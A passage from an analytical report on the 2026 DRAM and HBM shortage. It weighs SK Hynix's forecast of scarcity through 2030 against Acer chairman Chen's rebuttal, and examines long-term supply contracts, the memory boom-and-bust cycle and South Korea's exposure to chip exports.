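Kwak's July statement extends furthest into the future but has the narrowest scope. He told Reuters that customers' demand would exceed "our supply capacity even beyond 2030", as Yang and Li reported. That forecast covers only SK Hynix, which has less than a third of the DRAM market, so the company could be turning customers away in 2031 while Samsung, Micron and CXMT had spare chips. Only his other claim, that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, was about the whole market.

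In August Kwak was more cautious about the date and applied his forecast to the whole market. At the ground-breaking for SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana, he said nobody could know exactly how long the shortage would last, but the company expected it to continue to the end of 2030, according to 赵, in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底*. 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) adds that Kwak saw no sign of oversupply but conceded that difficulties could arise after AI demand peaked.

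The 2030 date was later than the company's previous one, at least for some products. SK Hynix had earlier expected conventional DRAM to stay in short supply until 2028, according to Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026), which links the change to AI customers' growing interest in custom HBM. A longer HBM shortage could keep conventional DRAM scarce too, because the two share wafers, but the makers could instead meet later growth in HBM demand from new factories.

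Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) lists the reasons given with the October statement: difficult manufacturing processes, the time it takes to build factories, and demand that comes first from AI for businesses and consumers and later from "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars.

### The premises behind the date

Together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

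1. AI companies' demand for memory keeps growing.
2. New wafer capacity takes four to five years to add.
3. High prices do not reduce demand enough to close the gap.
4. Rival memory makers do not fill it.

SK Hynix supports the first premise with what it calls a virtuous cycle. According to ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026), AI raises productivity and brings in new revenue from software development, search and customer service, and AI companies invest that revenue in more data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said in June that AI memory would be in short supply for several years. His view deserves some weight because Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone and would like to pay less for it, though Nvidia's share price also depends on confidence in AI.

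The company's contracts are better evidence of demand. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years. A customer that signed in 2026 is committed until about 2031, and would be unlikely to do that if it expected memory to be plentiful in 2028. But the agreements cover just over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company has given no figure for 2029 or 2030. Prices also move with the market within a range agreed with each customer, so a contract for 2030 does not mean the customer expects high prices that year.

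The cycle can also break if AI revenue disappoints or investors become less willing to finance data centres. Ganglani reports that by the end of October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their peak, largely because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. That month the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast if American technology companies cut their spending on infrastructure. Physical AI is the weakest part of the case, since robots would have to become a large source of memory demand within about four years to matter before 2030.

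Investors' doubts can also prolong a shortage. In October SK Hynix called off the stock market listing of Solidigm, its American NAND flash subsidiary, because of poor market conditions. Solidigm had planned to use the money it raised to expand production.

The second premise largely determines the date. Chey spoke in March 2026, and adding four or five years gives a date between March 2030 and March 2031. Chen makes a similar calculation with a much shorter construction time. Chen told reporters that a new factory usually takes 18 months to two years from ground-breaking to output, and counted from the start of the shortage in late 2025, according to MoneyDJ's *記憶體真的缺貨？陳俊聖* (2026).

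The table applies both estimates and SK Hynix's own timeline for its first Yongin factory to a project that started in late 2025.

| Construction time | First output |
|---|---|
| 1.5–2 years (Chen) | Mid-2027 to late 2027 |
| Almost 3 years (Yongin) | Late 2028 |
| 4–5 years (Chey) | Late 2029 to late 2030 |

Yongin is the best guide to how long a new factory takes to build on a prepared site, while Chen's figure fits the conversion of an existing factory, such as Micron's in Tongluo. Raising output and yield takes another 6 to 18 months, so a factory started in late 2025 on a prepared site would reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2030, close to SK Hynix's date. But SK Hynix and Micron had started some factories before the shortage, and those will deliver chips earlier.

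High prices have already reduced demand, which counts against the third premise. The newsletter techsoda cites forecasts for 2026 from TrendForce, that phone shipments would fall by 15–20%, and from IDC, that PC shipments would fall by 11.3%. By December IDC expected a steeper fall for PCs. But phones, PCs and everything else outside data centres use only about 49% of DRAM. If all these buyers cut their purchases by 15%, total demand would fall by

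0.49 × 15% = 7.4%,

which is little more than a third of a 20% gap. To close the whole gap on their own, they would have to buy 41% less. Data centres would therefore have to cut their orders too, and so far there are only limited signs of this, such as smaller server modules and weaker buying by Chinese cloud companies.

Falling device sales could eventually hurt demand for AI. Duan Xiting, a senior vice-president at Silicon Motion, which makes controllers for SSDs, argued in techsoda that AI companies need phones, PCs, cars and robots to put AI to use, and that data centres are taking the components these devices need. Silicon Motion sells to makers of such devices, so the argument also serves its customers' interests.

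The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with rivals' growth and investment. SK Hynix had 57% of the HBM market in the Counterpoint figures that Reuters cited in March, but 50% in the second quarter. CXMT's output could grow by 40% a year until 2028, and in July Micron raised its US investment plan from $200 billion to more than $250 billion. Micron's plan runs to 2035, however, so much of that money will not add supply before 2030. Rivals would have to grow very fast to close a 20% supply gap by 2028 on their own, but slower demand would also narrow it.

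### How long a gap takes to close

The time needed depends on the size of the gap and on how much faster supply grows than demand. If supply covers a share s of demand at the start, then

years = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln[(1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose supply covers 80% of demand, as in Chey's figure, and grows by 25% a year. If demand grows by 18% a year, the gap closes after

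ln(1.25) ÷ ln(1.25 ÷ 1.18) = 0.223 ÷ 0.0576 = 3.9 years.

If demand grows by 10% a year, it takes only 1.7 years. Counting from March 2026, the first result falls in early 2030 and the second around the end of 2027. Lowering annual demand growth by eight percentage points is therefore enough to move the result from SK Hynix's date to one close to Chen's.

The next table shows the years needed for other starting points, still with supply growing by 25% a year.

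| Supply at the start, as a share of demand | Demand grows 10% a year | Demand grows 18% a year | Demand grows 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The starting gap between supply and demand matters as much as their growth rates, and nobody knows its size well. Chey's 20% figure refers to wafers and may include inflated orders. Goldman Sachs expects a gap of only 5.1% in 2027.

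Supply growth of 25% a year is also optimistic. The factory schedules suggest that the world will produce 30–70% more DRAM in 2029 than in 2026. If supply covered 80% of demand in 2026, the gap would close by 2029 only if demand grew by no more than about 1–11% a year. If supply covered 95%, demand could grow by about 7–17% a year and the gap would still close.

Bank forecasts can produce an end date of either 2028 or 2030. UBS's growth rates for 2027 imply a supply shortfall of 12.4% of demand. If supply then grew by 22% a year and demand by 17%, the rates Goldman expects for 2028, the shortfall would take 3.2 years to close, which is autumn 2030 if counted from the middle of 2027. With Goldman's shortfall of 5.1%, the same growth rates would close it by autumn 2028. UBS does not expect the shortage to last until 2030 (its earliest end date is the second quarter of 2028), so it presumably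 expects supply to catch up faster after 2027.

A shortage lasting to 2030 is therefore possible, but only if the gap in 2027 is large and demand grows almost as fast as supply for several years. Four years of 17% growth would nearly double demand.

### Chen's case

Chen answered reporters' questions at a management and AI forum in Taiwan on 19 September, and DigiTimes published its report the next day. According to Lee (2026), in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*, Chen said that PC parts were becoming easier to get, that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5, and that some suppliers' price increases were hard to justify. Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported his bluntest remark, "It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030!", and TechRadar's *'It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030'* carried it in English translation.

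Chen said prices no longer moved in one direction, with some sellers quoting high prices while others hurried to sell cheaply. DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 were plentiful, he said, and DDR4 was getting cheaper. The parts still in short supply went mainly into machines built around new chips such as Nvidia's N1X. These machines are expensive and make up a small part of Acer's shipments. In 上報's *記憶體真的缺貨？宏碁董座曝市場真相* (2026), Chen goes further and calls DDR4 oversupplied.

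Chen's second argument is that Chinese memory makers keep adding capacity and will push prices down. Third, Chen accused the big memory makers of talking about a shortage to 2030 because they want to keep their high gross margins for as long as possible, according to *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears* (Morales, 2026).

Even so, Acer expected to raise its PC prices by 5–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on how much memory and storage a model has, and to raise them again in early 2027. According to TechSpot, Chen expected prices to peak in the first half of 2027, while MoneyDJ reports that he expected a peak around the middle of the year and a fall by year-end. PC prices are slower to fall because they follow component prices by about half a year, as Chen explained in 三立新聞網's *電腦漲勢見反轉？* (2026).

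### Testing Chen's claims

The claim about supply is true of some products Acer buys, such as SSDs for PCs, but not of server modules or the DDR4 in consumer and network devices. Chen may have been thinking of DDR4 for PCs.

Chen also expected Acer to pay less on average for memory and SSDs in 2027 than in 2026. For DRAM, prices in 2027 would have to average more than 21% below their level in the fourth quarter of 2026. Based on the midpoints of TrendForce's price increases, a chip that cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025 cost an average of about $47 over 2026, but about $60 in the fourth quarter. TrendForce instead expects DRAM prices to keep rising in the first half of 2027 and to be flat or slightly higher after that. If TrendForce is right, the half-year delay means that more expensive DRAM will still be pushing up PC prices at the end of 2027, although cheaper SSDs could offset some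 of this.

Chen's earlier forecasts have a fair record. DIGITIMES's *Memory chip shortage will last until mid-2026, says Acer CEO* reports that Chen expected the shortages of memory and processors to remain unresolved "at least until mid-2026". The headline left out "at least", which made a minimum into an end date. The shortage did last beyond mid-2026, which is consistent with Chen's forecast but not with the headline. This is little evidence that Chen can predict when the shortage will end, because one lasting to 2030 would have fitted the forecast equally well.

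In June, Chen said that PC price rises were slowing and that shipments might fall in the second half of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *宏碁備料推升庫存創高 陳俊聖：PC售價漲勢趨緩* (2026). Shipments did fall, by 20% in the third quarter. But three months after Chen's remarks, Acer was planning price increases of up to 20%.

News after September supported Chen's view more on storage than on DRAM. By late November, TrendForce expected NAND flash prices to fall in 2027, while DDR5 kits in American shops were still getting more expensive. BNP Paribas revised its forecast for a balanced memory market to mid-2027, when Chen also expects component prices to ease.

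PC memory could become easier to get in 2027 even if Chen is wrong about new factories, because forecasters expect PC shipments to fall faster than the supply of PC DRAM. This would not contradict SK Hynix's forecast, because its data-centre customers could still be short of memory.

### Replies to Chen

A day after Chen spoke, the analyst Zhou Daiyun told investors that Chen was right about memory for PCs, but that server memory and HBM were still in short supply, according to 三立新聞網's *股民聽到「記憶體不缺」嚇壞！專家曝「3指標轉弱」才危險* (2026). Zhou advised selling large amounts of memory shares only if cloud companies' capital spending, HBM contract prices and memory companies' gross margins all weakened together.

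By early December these three signs had not weakened together. HBM prices were set to rise in 2027, SK Hynix's operating margin had reached 80%, and analysts still expected hyperscalers to spend more in 2027. But margins and agreed prices react slowly, so they could stay high for some months after new orders began to fall. Zhou's rule was also meant for shareholders, and those who waited for the signs had already lost about half of their shares' peak value.

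Pua of Phison replied sarcastically that only Acer was not suffering (NOWnews, *記憶體到底缺不缺？*, 2026). Kuo Che-jung, a Taiwanese stock analyst, said Chen did not understand the AI trend and suggested that his comments were sour grapes, comparing Acer with Wistron, whose shares had risen eightfold after it moved into AI servers (三立新聞網, *郭哲榮怒了！*, 2026). Wistron's success may explain why Chen would like the AI boom to end, but it doesn't show how much DDR4 Acer's suppliers can deliver.

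Other companies' forecasts are mostly closer to SK Hynix's:

- Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, said earlier in 2026 that the shortage would continue beyond 2027, and by the end of September the company expected it to last past 2028.
- Samsung expected in July that the shortage would last beyond 2028.
- Lenovo forecast that PC memory would stay very expensive until 2030, according to HotHardware.
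- Adata's chairman said in July that the shortage could last another decade despite the makers' new factories, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*.

Lenovo's forecast stands out because Lenovo, like Acer, buys memory. The forecast is also about prices, which can stay high after customers can get all the chips they order. Predicting expensive memory may help Lenovo explain its own price increases, but it gives Lenovo's suppliers no reason to lower their prices.

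### What each side gains

SK Hynix benefits when customers and investors expect a long shortage. A cloud company that expects to run short of memory in 2029 is more willing to sign a five-year agreement, and shareholders value high profits more if they expect them to last. Kwak made the July forecast on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, and the company had already been considering that listing when Chey spoke in March. The October forecast came with record results, and the shares rose 10.9% that day. The whole South Korean market rose 6.6%, so at least part of the gain had other causes.

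But the forecast also carries risks for SK Hynix, because it encourages rivals to build factories and customers to design products that need less memory. A company that only wanted to protect its margins might say less about the shortage.

SK Hynix's spending is better evidence than its statements, although it does not settle the matter. The company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia. This looks like restraint, which would fit Chen's accusation. However, a lack of finished clean rooms limits how much SK Hynix can usefully spend in one year. It has brought its first Yongin clean room forward by three months and expects to invest considerably more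 in 2027. It has also kept the option of changing the size and timing of that investment, which it would need less if it were certain that the shortage would last through 2030.

Acer's main interest is in cheaper memory, which would let it sell more PCs. Suppliers may accept lower prices in the next negotiation if they believe that prices are about to fall. But Chen's remarks are somewhat more credible because they may also discourage customers from buying an Acer laptop before late 2027.

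Acer's large stock of parts complicates this. Early in September, Chen said Acer had built up low-priced inventory in advance, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁：記憶體漲幅減緩* (2026). Two weeks later, Chen denied that Acer was hoarding cheap parts to profit from rising prices, but said its inventory was still near a record. Acer values its parts at a moving average of what it paid. If it holds 100 memory modules bought at $100 each and buys another 100 at $200 each, its average cost is $150. If the market price then drops to $120, a competitor without stock can build the same laptop for $30 less per module.

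A sudden fall in prices would therefore hurt Acer at first. The company would gain most if prices fell slowly after it had used up its expensive parts, which is roughly what Chen predicts for 2027.

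## Whether AI demand has ended the boom-and-bust cycle

The previous two memory booms peaked in 2018 and 2021, and both ended in a glut in which prices fell by about two thirds. SK Hynix's leaders argue that AI has changed this pattern, mainly because customers now commit to buying memory for years ahead. No large fall in prices has yet tested those commitments, but by autumn 2026 many investors expected one.

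### How the cycle works

When memory is scarce, prices and profits rise, and manufacturers all decide to build factories at about the same time. The new output arrives around three years later, whatever demand is by then. Each manufacturer also wants to defend its market share, so together they tend to build more than the market needs.

Suppose demand grows by 10 units a year, and three makers respond to a shortage by each building a factory for 20 units.

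| Year | Demand | Supply | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | Each maker starts a factory |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | Prices rise |
| 3 | 130 | 100 | Prices and profits peak |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | The factories open, prices collapse and the makers stop building |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | The glut shrinks |
| 6 | 160 | 160 | Demand catches up |
| 7 | 170 | 160 | A new shortage begins, and no new factory is ready |

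Two factories would have been exactly enough for year 4, but none of the makers wanted to be the one that did not build.

Prices fall so far in a glut because makers keep producing. If a chip costs $3 to make, and $2 of that pays for a factory that already exists, the maker loses less by selling the chip for $1.50 than by stopping production. Since DDR5 chips are largely interchangeable, customers buy from whichever maker charges the least.

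### The busts of 2019 and 2023

The table shows DRAMeXchange's contract price for an 8-gigabit DDR4 PC chip and SK Hynix's results. The 2026 profit covers the first nine months and comes from 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

| Year | Price of the chip | SK Hynix's operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $8.19 (September, peak) | 20.8 trillion won | 52% |
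| 2019 | $2.81 (December) | 2.7 trillion won | 10% |
| 2021 | $4.10 (July, peak) | 12.4 trillion won | 29% |
| 2023 | $1.30 (September, low) | –7.7 trillion won | –24% |
| 2026 | $20 (May) | 181.5 trillion won | 77% |

The price fell by 66% after the first boom and by 68% after the second.

Much of the demand in 2017 and 2018 came from cloud companies' data centres, as it does now. In late 2018 these companies cut their orders and used up the memory they had in stock. The 2021 boom depended more on PCs that people bought during the pandemic.

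Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 fiscal year, from $30.7 billion to $15.5 billion, and it sold its chips for less than they cost to make. The Chinese newsletter AI超维度 (2026) reports in *内存厂还会有周期吗？* that Micron lost $5.8 billion even though it had cut its investment by 36%. Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, later recalled that large customers with full warehouses had pushed the price of 8 gigabytes of DRAM from about $30 to about $10.

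AI超维度 writes that in every boom someone wrongly said this time was different. Memory makers' decisions suggest they shared some of this optimism. In May 2018, four months before DRAM prices peaked, Micron announced plans to buy back up to $10 billion of its shares. In October 2025, SK Hynix described the new boom as "different from eight years ago", according to The Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*.

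### Over, longer or milder

Claims that the cycle has changed can mean different things for buyers. If the cycle is only longer, memory will still become cheap, but later. If downturns are milder, memory may never again be as cheap as it was in 2023.

| Claim | What happens after the boom | Who comes closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle is over | Supply follows orders, so no glut develops | Kwak, in October |
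| The cycle is longer | A glut comes later than usual | Chey, in August |
| Downturns will be milder | Demand or profits fall less than before | Kwak, in August, and AI超维度, in September |

Chey, the chairman of SK Group, said on 13 August that the cycle still existed but had become much longer because AI agents need so much memory, 中新经纬 reports. A month earlier, he told South Korean reporters that cycles still depended on supply and demand, but that demand was growing much faster than SK Hynix could add supply, according to News1 (2026), in *최태원 "반도체, 옛날같은 사이클로 안움직인다"*.

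Kwak, the chief executive of SK Hynix, said on 27 August that the next downturn would differ from those of past decades. He expected demand to slow or stay at the planned level rather than fall sharply, 赵 reports. In October, 박 reports, Kwak went further and described long-term contracts as a change in the structure of the industry, but he did not say that prices would never collapse again.

In September AI超维度 made the most detailed case that the boom-and-bust pattern had broken. It cited AI demand, customised HBM and binding contracts, but concluded that memory would still have cycles and that makers might avoid huge losses in the next one. Others that month expected a fairly ordinary cycle. The consultancy Sigmaintell saw a possible downturn in 2029, and Acer's chief executive expected Chinese factories to push prices down much sooner.

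Hsiao (2026) is more cautious than Kwak, writing in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that the boom-and-bust pattern is giving way "for now".

### What the long-term agreements contain

Long-term agreements are the main new element. In October 2025, SK Hynix was already describing a move towards taking orders before producing chips, according to Alpha Spread's summary of its results call. In 2026, all three large makers signed agreements that usually last five years.

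The table combines a comparison from *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) with the companies' later figures. Samsung's later figures come from *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 10 large customers, 10 more in talks (October) | 14 customers (October) | 16 agreements (end of July) |
| Volume | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Over 75% of output in 2027 |
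| Length | Five years, extended by a year every year | Usually five years | Mostly 2026 to 2030 |
| Price | Minimum for conventional products | Follows the market within an agreed range | Minimum and maximum |
| Security | Prepayments | Deposits | Deposits, and payment for memory the customer does not take |

Makers and customers renegotiate the price every year or half-year within the agreed limits, 박 reports. Micron's terms are the strictest the companies have described. By the end of July, 14 of its agreements were worth about $100 billion at the minimum prices. Customers had backed them with $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash.

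SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out", but the transcript in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, shows that it was counting demand still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. Some reports therefore go too far in saying that the company has sold all its output until 2029. SK Hynix intends to keep signed agreements at just over half of its capacity and use the rest flexibly, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. A customer that is still negotiating can also change its mind without paying anything.

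Nvidia, SK Hynix's most important customer, may have committed to less than the usual five years. 박 reports that in June the two companies announced a supply agreement lasting at least two years.

### Whether the contracts would hold

AI超维度 tested the agreements against Micron's 2023 results. It kept the actual volumes and costs but assumed half of the revenue came from contracts with a minimum price that gave Micron a gross margin of 62%. Gross margin and cash flow then turned positive. Contracts for 41% to 49% of revenue would have been enough to avoid the losses.

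The result depends on what customers would have had to pay. Micron's chips cost $16.95 billion to make that year and sold for $15.54 billion. At a 62% margin, the same chips would have sold for

16.95 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = $44.6 billion,

or 2.9 times the market price. Because contract chips cost so much more, they could bring in half of the revenue while making up only about a quarter of the volume. The test therefore assumes that customers would have paid nearly three times the market price for a quarter of Micron's chips, at a time when they had too much memory already.

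A customer has more reason to break a contract the further the market price falls below the minimum. If it only risks losing its deposit, breaking the contract pays when

market price < minimum price × (1 − deposit as a share of the contract).

For Micron, the deposits and other commitments come to about 22% of the minimum contract value. Its gross margin was 84.6% in the quarter to the end of May 2026, so its chips cost 15.4% of what they sold for. A minimum price with a margin of 62% would be

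15.4% ÷ 0.38 = 40.5%

of the price at that time. Breaking the contract would start to pay at 0.405 × 0.78 = 32% of that price, which is a fall of 68%.

This is the same as the fall between 2021 and 2023, so the deposits might be just large enough for a repeat of that bust. But conventional DRAM prices would have to fall about 78% from their level in the second quarter of 2026 to return to that of the third quarter of 2025, and many customers would then want to renegotiate. The calculation is rough, because Micron's margin covers many products and the 62% applies only to some agreements.

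Customers also have reasons to honor their contracts. Micron can sue for payment under its take-or-pay clauses, and a cloud company that breaks its contract may be supplied last in the next shortage. The largest cloud companies can afford to pay. AI labs that depend on investors are a greater risk, and 박 mentions speculation that the AI companies finishing negotiations with Samsung in August included OpenAI and Anthropic.

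Earlier long-term agreements gave memory makers little protection. Micron said in late 2021 that about three quarters of its revenue came under such agreements, up from around a tenth five years before. The agreements covered volumes but mostly did not fix prices, and Micron's revenue still halved in fiscal 2023.

The solar industry is a closer comparison. When polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, ran short in the 2000s, buyers signed long take-or-pay contracts with prepayments. The price then fell by more than 90%, and many buyers renegotiated or stopped buying. Hemlock, an American supplier, won a judgment of almost $800 million against a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017. Microsoft or Google would be much better able to pay such a judgment.

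Even if the contracts hold, they may make prices less stable for buyers without them. Suppose the makers produce 100 units and have sold 60 under contracts. If total demand falls by 10 units and the contract customers still take their 60, the other buyers need only 30 of the remaining 40. A 10% fall in total demand would then be a 25% fall in the uncontracted part of the market, where small PC makers and module makers buy. These buyers suffer most in the shortage, but they would also get the lowest prices in a glut.

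Bank of America takes a more favourable view. According to 박, it expects long-term agreements to make memory prices less volatile in general.

### Customised memory

Kwak argues that customised products should make a downturn milder. Memory makers used to sell only standard chips, which they could produce before they had a buyer. With HBM4, they can adapt the base chip under the memory stack to one customer's accelerator. The customer has to share its plans years ahead and repeat the testing if it then changes supplier. Supply should therefore follow orders more closely.

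HBM makes up only about 9% of DRAM bits and 22% of DRAM wafers. Most of the rest is standard memory such as DDR5, and NAND flash for SSDs is largely standard too. If HBM orders fell, manufacturers could use those wafers for DDR5 instead, which would spread the glut to standard products.

Customisation has a disadvantage for the maker as well. If a customer cancels an order, a finished stack with a base chip for one accelerator may have no other buyer, whereas the maker can sell DDR5 chips to somebody else, perhaps at a lower price.

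HBM customers have also changed their orders and suppliers during the shortage. Nvidia tested versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory than it had announced. 권 and 박 report that SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell by eight percentage points in one quarter, and that the research firm Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook it in the third quarter of 2026. Customers may find it hard to change suppliers for one generation of accelerator, but they can still divide their memory orders differently for the next.

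### A few customers and many new factories

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron depend largely on the same customers for their contracts. Samsung has signed agreements with the five largest data-centre companies, which the industry believes are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. If these companies cut spending together, all three chipmakers would have to enforce contracts against them at the same time. Samsung has since extended its agreements to phone, car and network companies, which spreads the risk a little.

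Export figures understate how much SK Hynix depends on American companies. Over the past year, its South Korean factories sent 50% of their memory exports to Taiwan and 41% to China and Hong Kong, according to *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026). But the United States accounted for 69% of the company's revenue in 2025. Much of the HBM sent to Taiwan goes on to the United States inside finished accelerators.

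SK Hynix cites forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending will grow by more than 60% in 2027 and that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow by about 40% a year until 2030. Other forecasts are much lower. The research firm Gartner expects growth in AI infrastructure spending to slow from 61% in 2026 to 19% by 2028, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects growth in the capital spending of large American and Chinese technology companies to drop from 95% to 13%, IntelliNews reports.

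Memory prices can fall without any cut in spending. Goldman Sachs expects supply to grow by 22% in 2028. If cloud companies spent 13% more on memory that year and received 22% more of it, the average price would change by a factor of

1.13 ÷ 1.22 = 0.93,

a fall of 7%. If their spending stayed flat, the price would fall by 18%.

Some of the demand also depends on borrowed money. According to IntelliNews, the Bank of Korea compared Nvidia's financing of its own customers' purchases with the dot-com boom of the 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products. SK Hynix rejected similar worries in July, saying that large technology companies were renting out data centres to earn money from what they had built, according to *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망* (박 and 권, 2026). SK Hynix's explanation does not show whether the tenants can pay.

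Memory chip makers are investing heavily again. Samsung plans to spend 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about 91% of it on chips, and SK Group announced in June that SK Hynix would double its wafer capacity within five years. AI超维度 reports that some customers told Chey they wanted five or six times the present capacity. These requests may be inflated, as other orders in a shortage may be.

SK Hynix said in July that a glut was unlikely because it was basing its expansion on confirmed demand. It can also delay equipping a finished building, which gives it more control than it had in earlier booms. But it cannot control what its rivals build. In the example with three factories, a maker that waits for firm orders still faces a glut if the other two makers build theirs and CXMT adds a third.

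### Profits and share prices

High margins may do more than contracts to protect memory makers from losses. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating costs of 21.3 trillion. If prices fell by 68%, as they did after 2021, and volumes and costs stayed the same, revenue would be 33.5 trillion won. The company would still make an operating profit of 12.2 trillion, a margin of 36%.

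| SK Hynix, per quarter | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won |
| Prices fall by 68% | 33.5 trillion won | 12.2 trillion won |
| Revenue returns to its level of a year earlier | 24.4 trillion won | 3.1 trillion won |

New factories will raise costs, so actual profits would probably be lower. But SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt at the end of September, nearly 13 times its operating loss in 2023, though it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. The claim that the next bust will not bring large losses is therefore plausible, even if some customers break their contracts. Still, a fall in profit from 83.3 to 12.2 trillion won is 85%, about as steep as the one in 2019.

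Shareholders seem to expect something like this. Between their peak in late June and 29 July, Samsung's shares fell nearly 40% and SK Hynix's nearly 50%. SK Hynix's shares fell 9.6% on the day it announced record second-quarter results. AI超维度 reports that prices fell so fast on 28 and 29 July that trading stopped automatically on both of South Korea's main stock markets.

In late October SK Hynix's shares were still just over 50% below their peak, although its quarterly operating profit had risen by 38% since the second quarter. The ratio of share price to quarterly operating profit had therefore fallen by about 64%. Ganglani says investors fear lower AI spending because of delays in building data centres and doubts about returns. Chip shares fell again in November.

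The fall in share prices also reduced SK Hynix's profit. SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter net profit of 39.8 trillion won, less than half of its operating profit. According to 董's transcript, the gap came mainly from a 22.9 trillion won loss on the value of its investments and 11.6 trillion won in currency losses.

Share prices are an early but unreliable sign of a bust. In 2018 SK Hynix's and Micron's shares peaked in late May, about four months before DRAM contract prices. In 2026 contract prices were still rising more than five months after the shares peaked. Investors may have misjudged when prices would fall, or the long contracts may have delayed the fall.

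### Risks to South Korea

South Korea now depends on memory far more than in earlier booms. Chips made up 24.4% of its exports in 2025, according to AMRO (2026), which monitors East Asian economies. In October 2026 they made up almost half, and their value had risen nearly 260% in a year to $56.4 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

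In July the Bank of Korea dismissed fears that the chip cycle had peaked and expected the boom to continue for some time (The Korea Times, *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns*, 2026). Chip exports in 2027 would be $50–100 billion below the bank's forecast, and economic growth about 0.4 percentage points lower, in its October scenario of lower American AI spending (冯, *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*, 2026). In August the bank had forecast 2.9% growth for 2027 (CCTV Finance, 2026).

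The scenario assumes that chip prices fall by only 10%. At October's rate, South Korea would export about $677 billion of chips a year, so a 10% fall in price would cost it about $68 billion, which is within the bank's range. Earlier busts were much worse. KED Global reported that chip exports fell 40% during the 2023 slump. At October's rate, a fall of that size would cost $271 billion a year.

A longer boom could also make South Korea more vulnerable. The Bank of Korea has warned of "Dutch disease", in which one successful industry draws workers and money away from the others, according to The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks*. Consumer spending fell 0.2% in the third quarter while the economy grew 1%. The government expects 28% more tax revenue in 2026 than in 2025, largely because of chips, and has proposed to spend 12.8% more in 2027. If memory prices collapsed,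 it would have to borrow more or cut that spending just as exports were falling.
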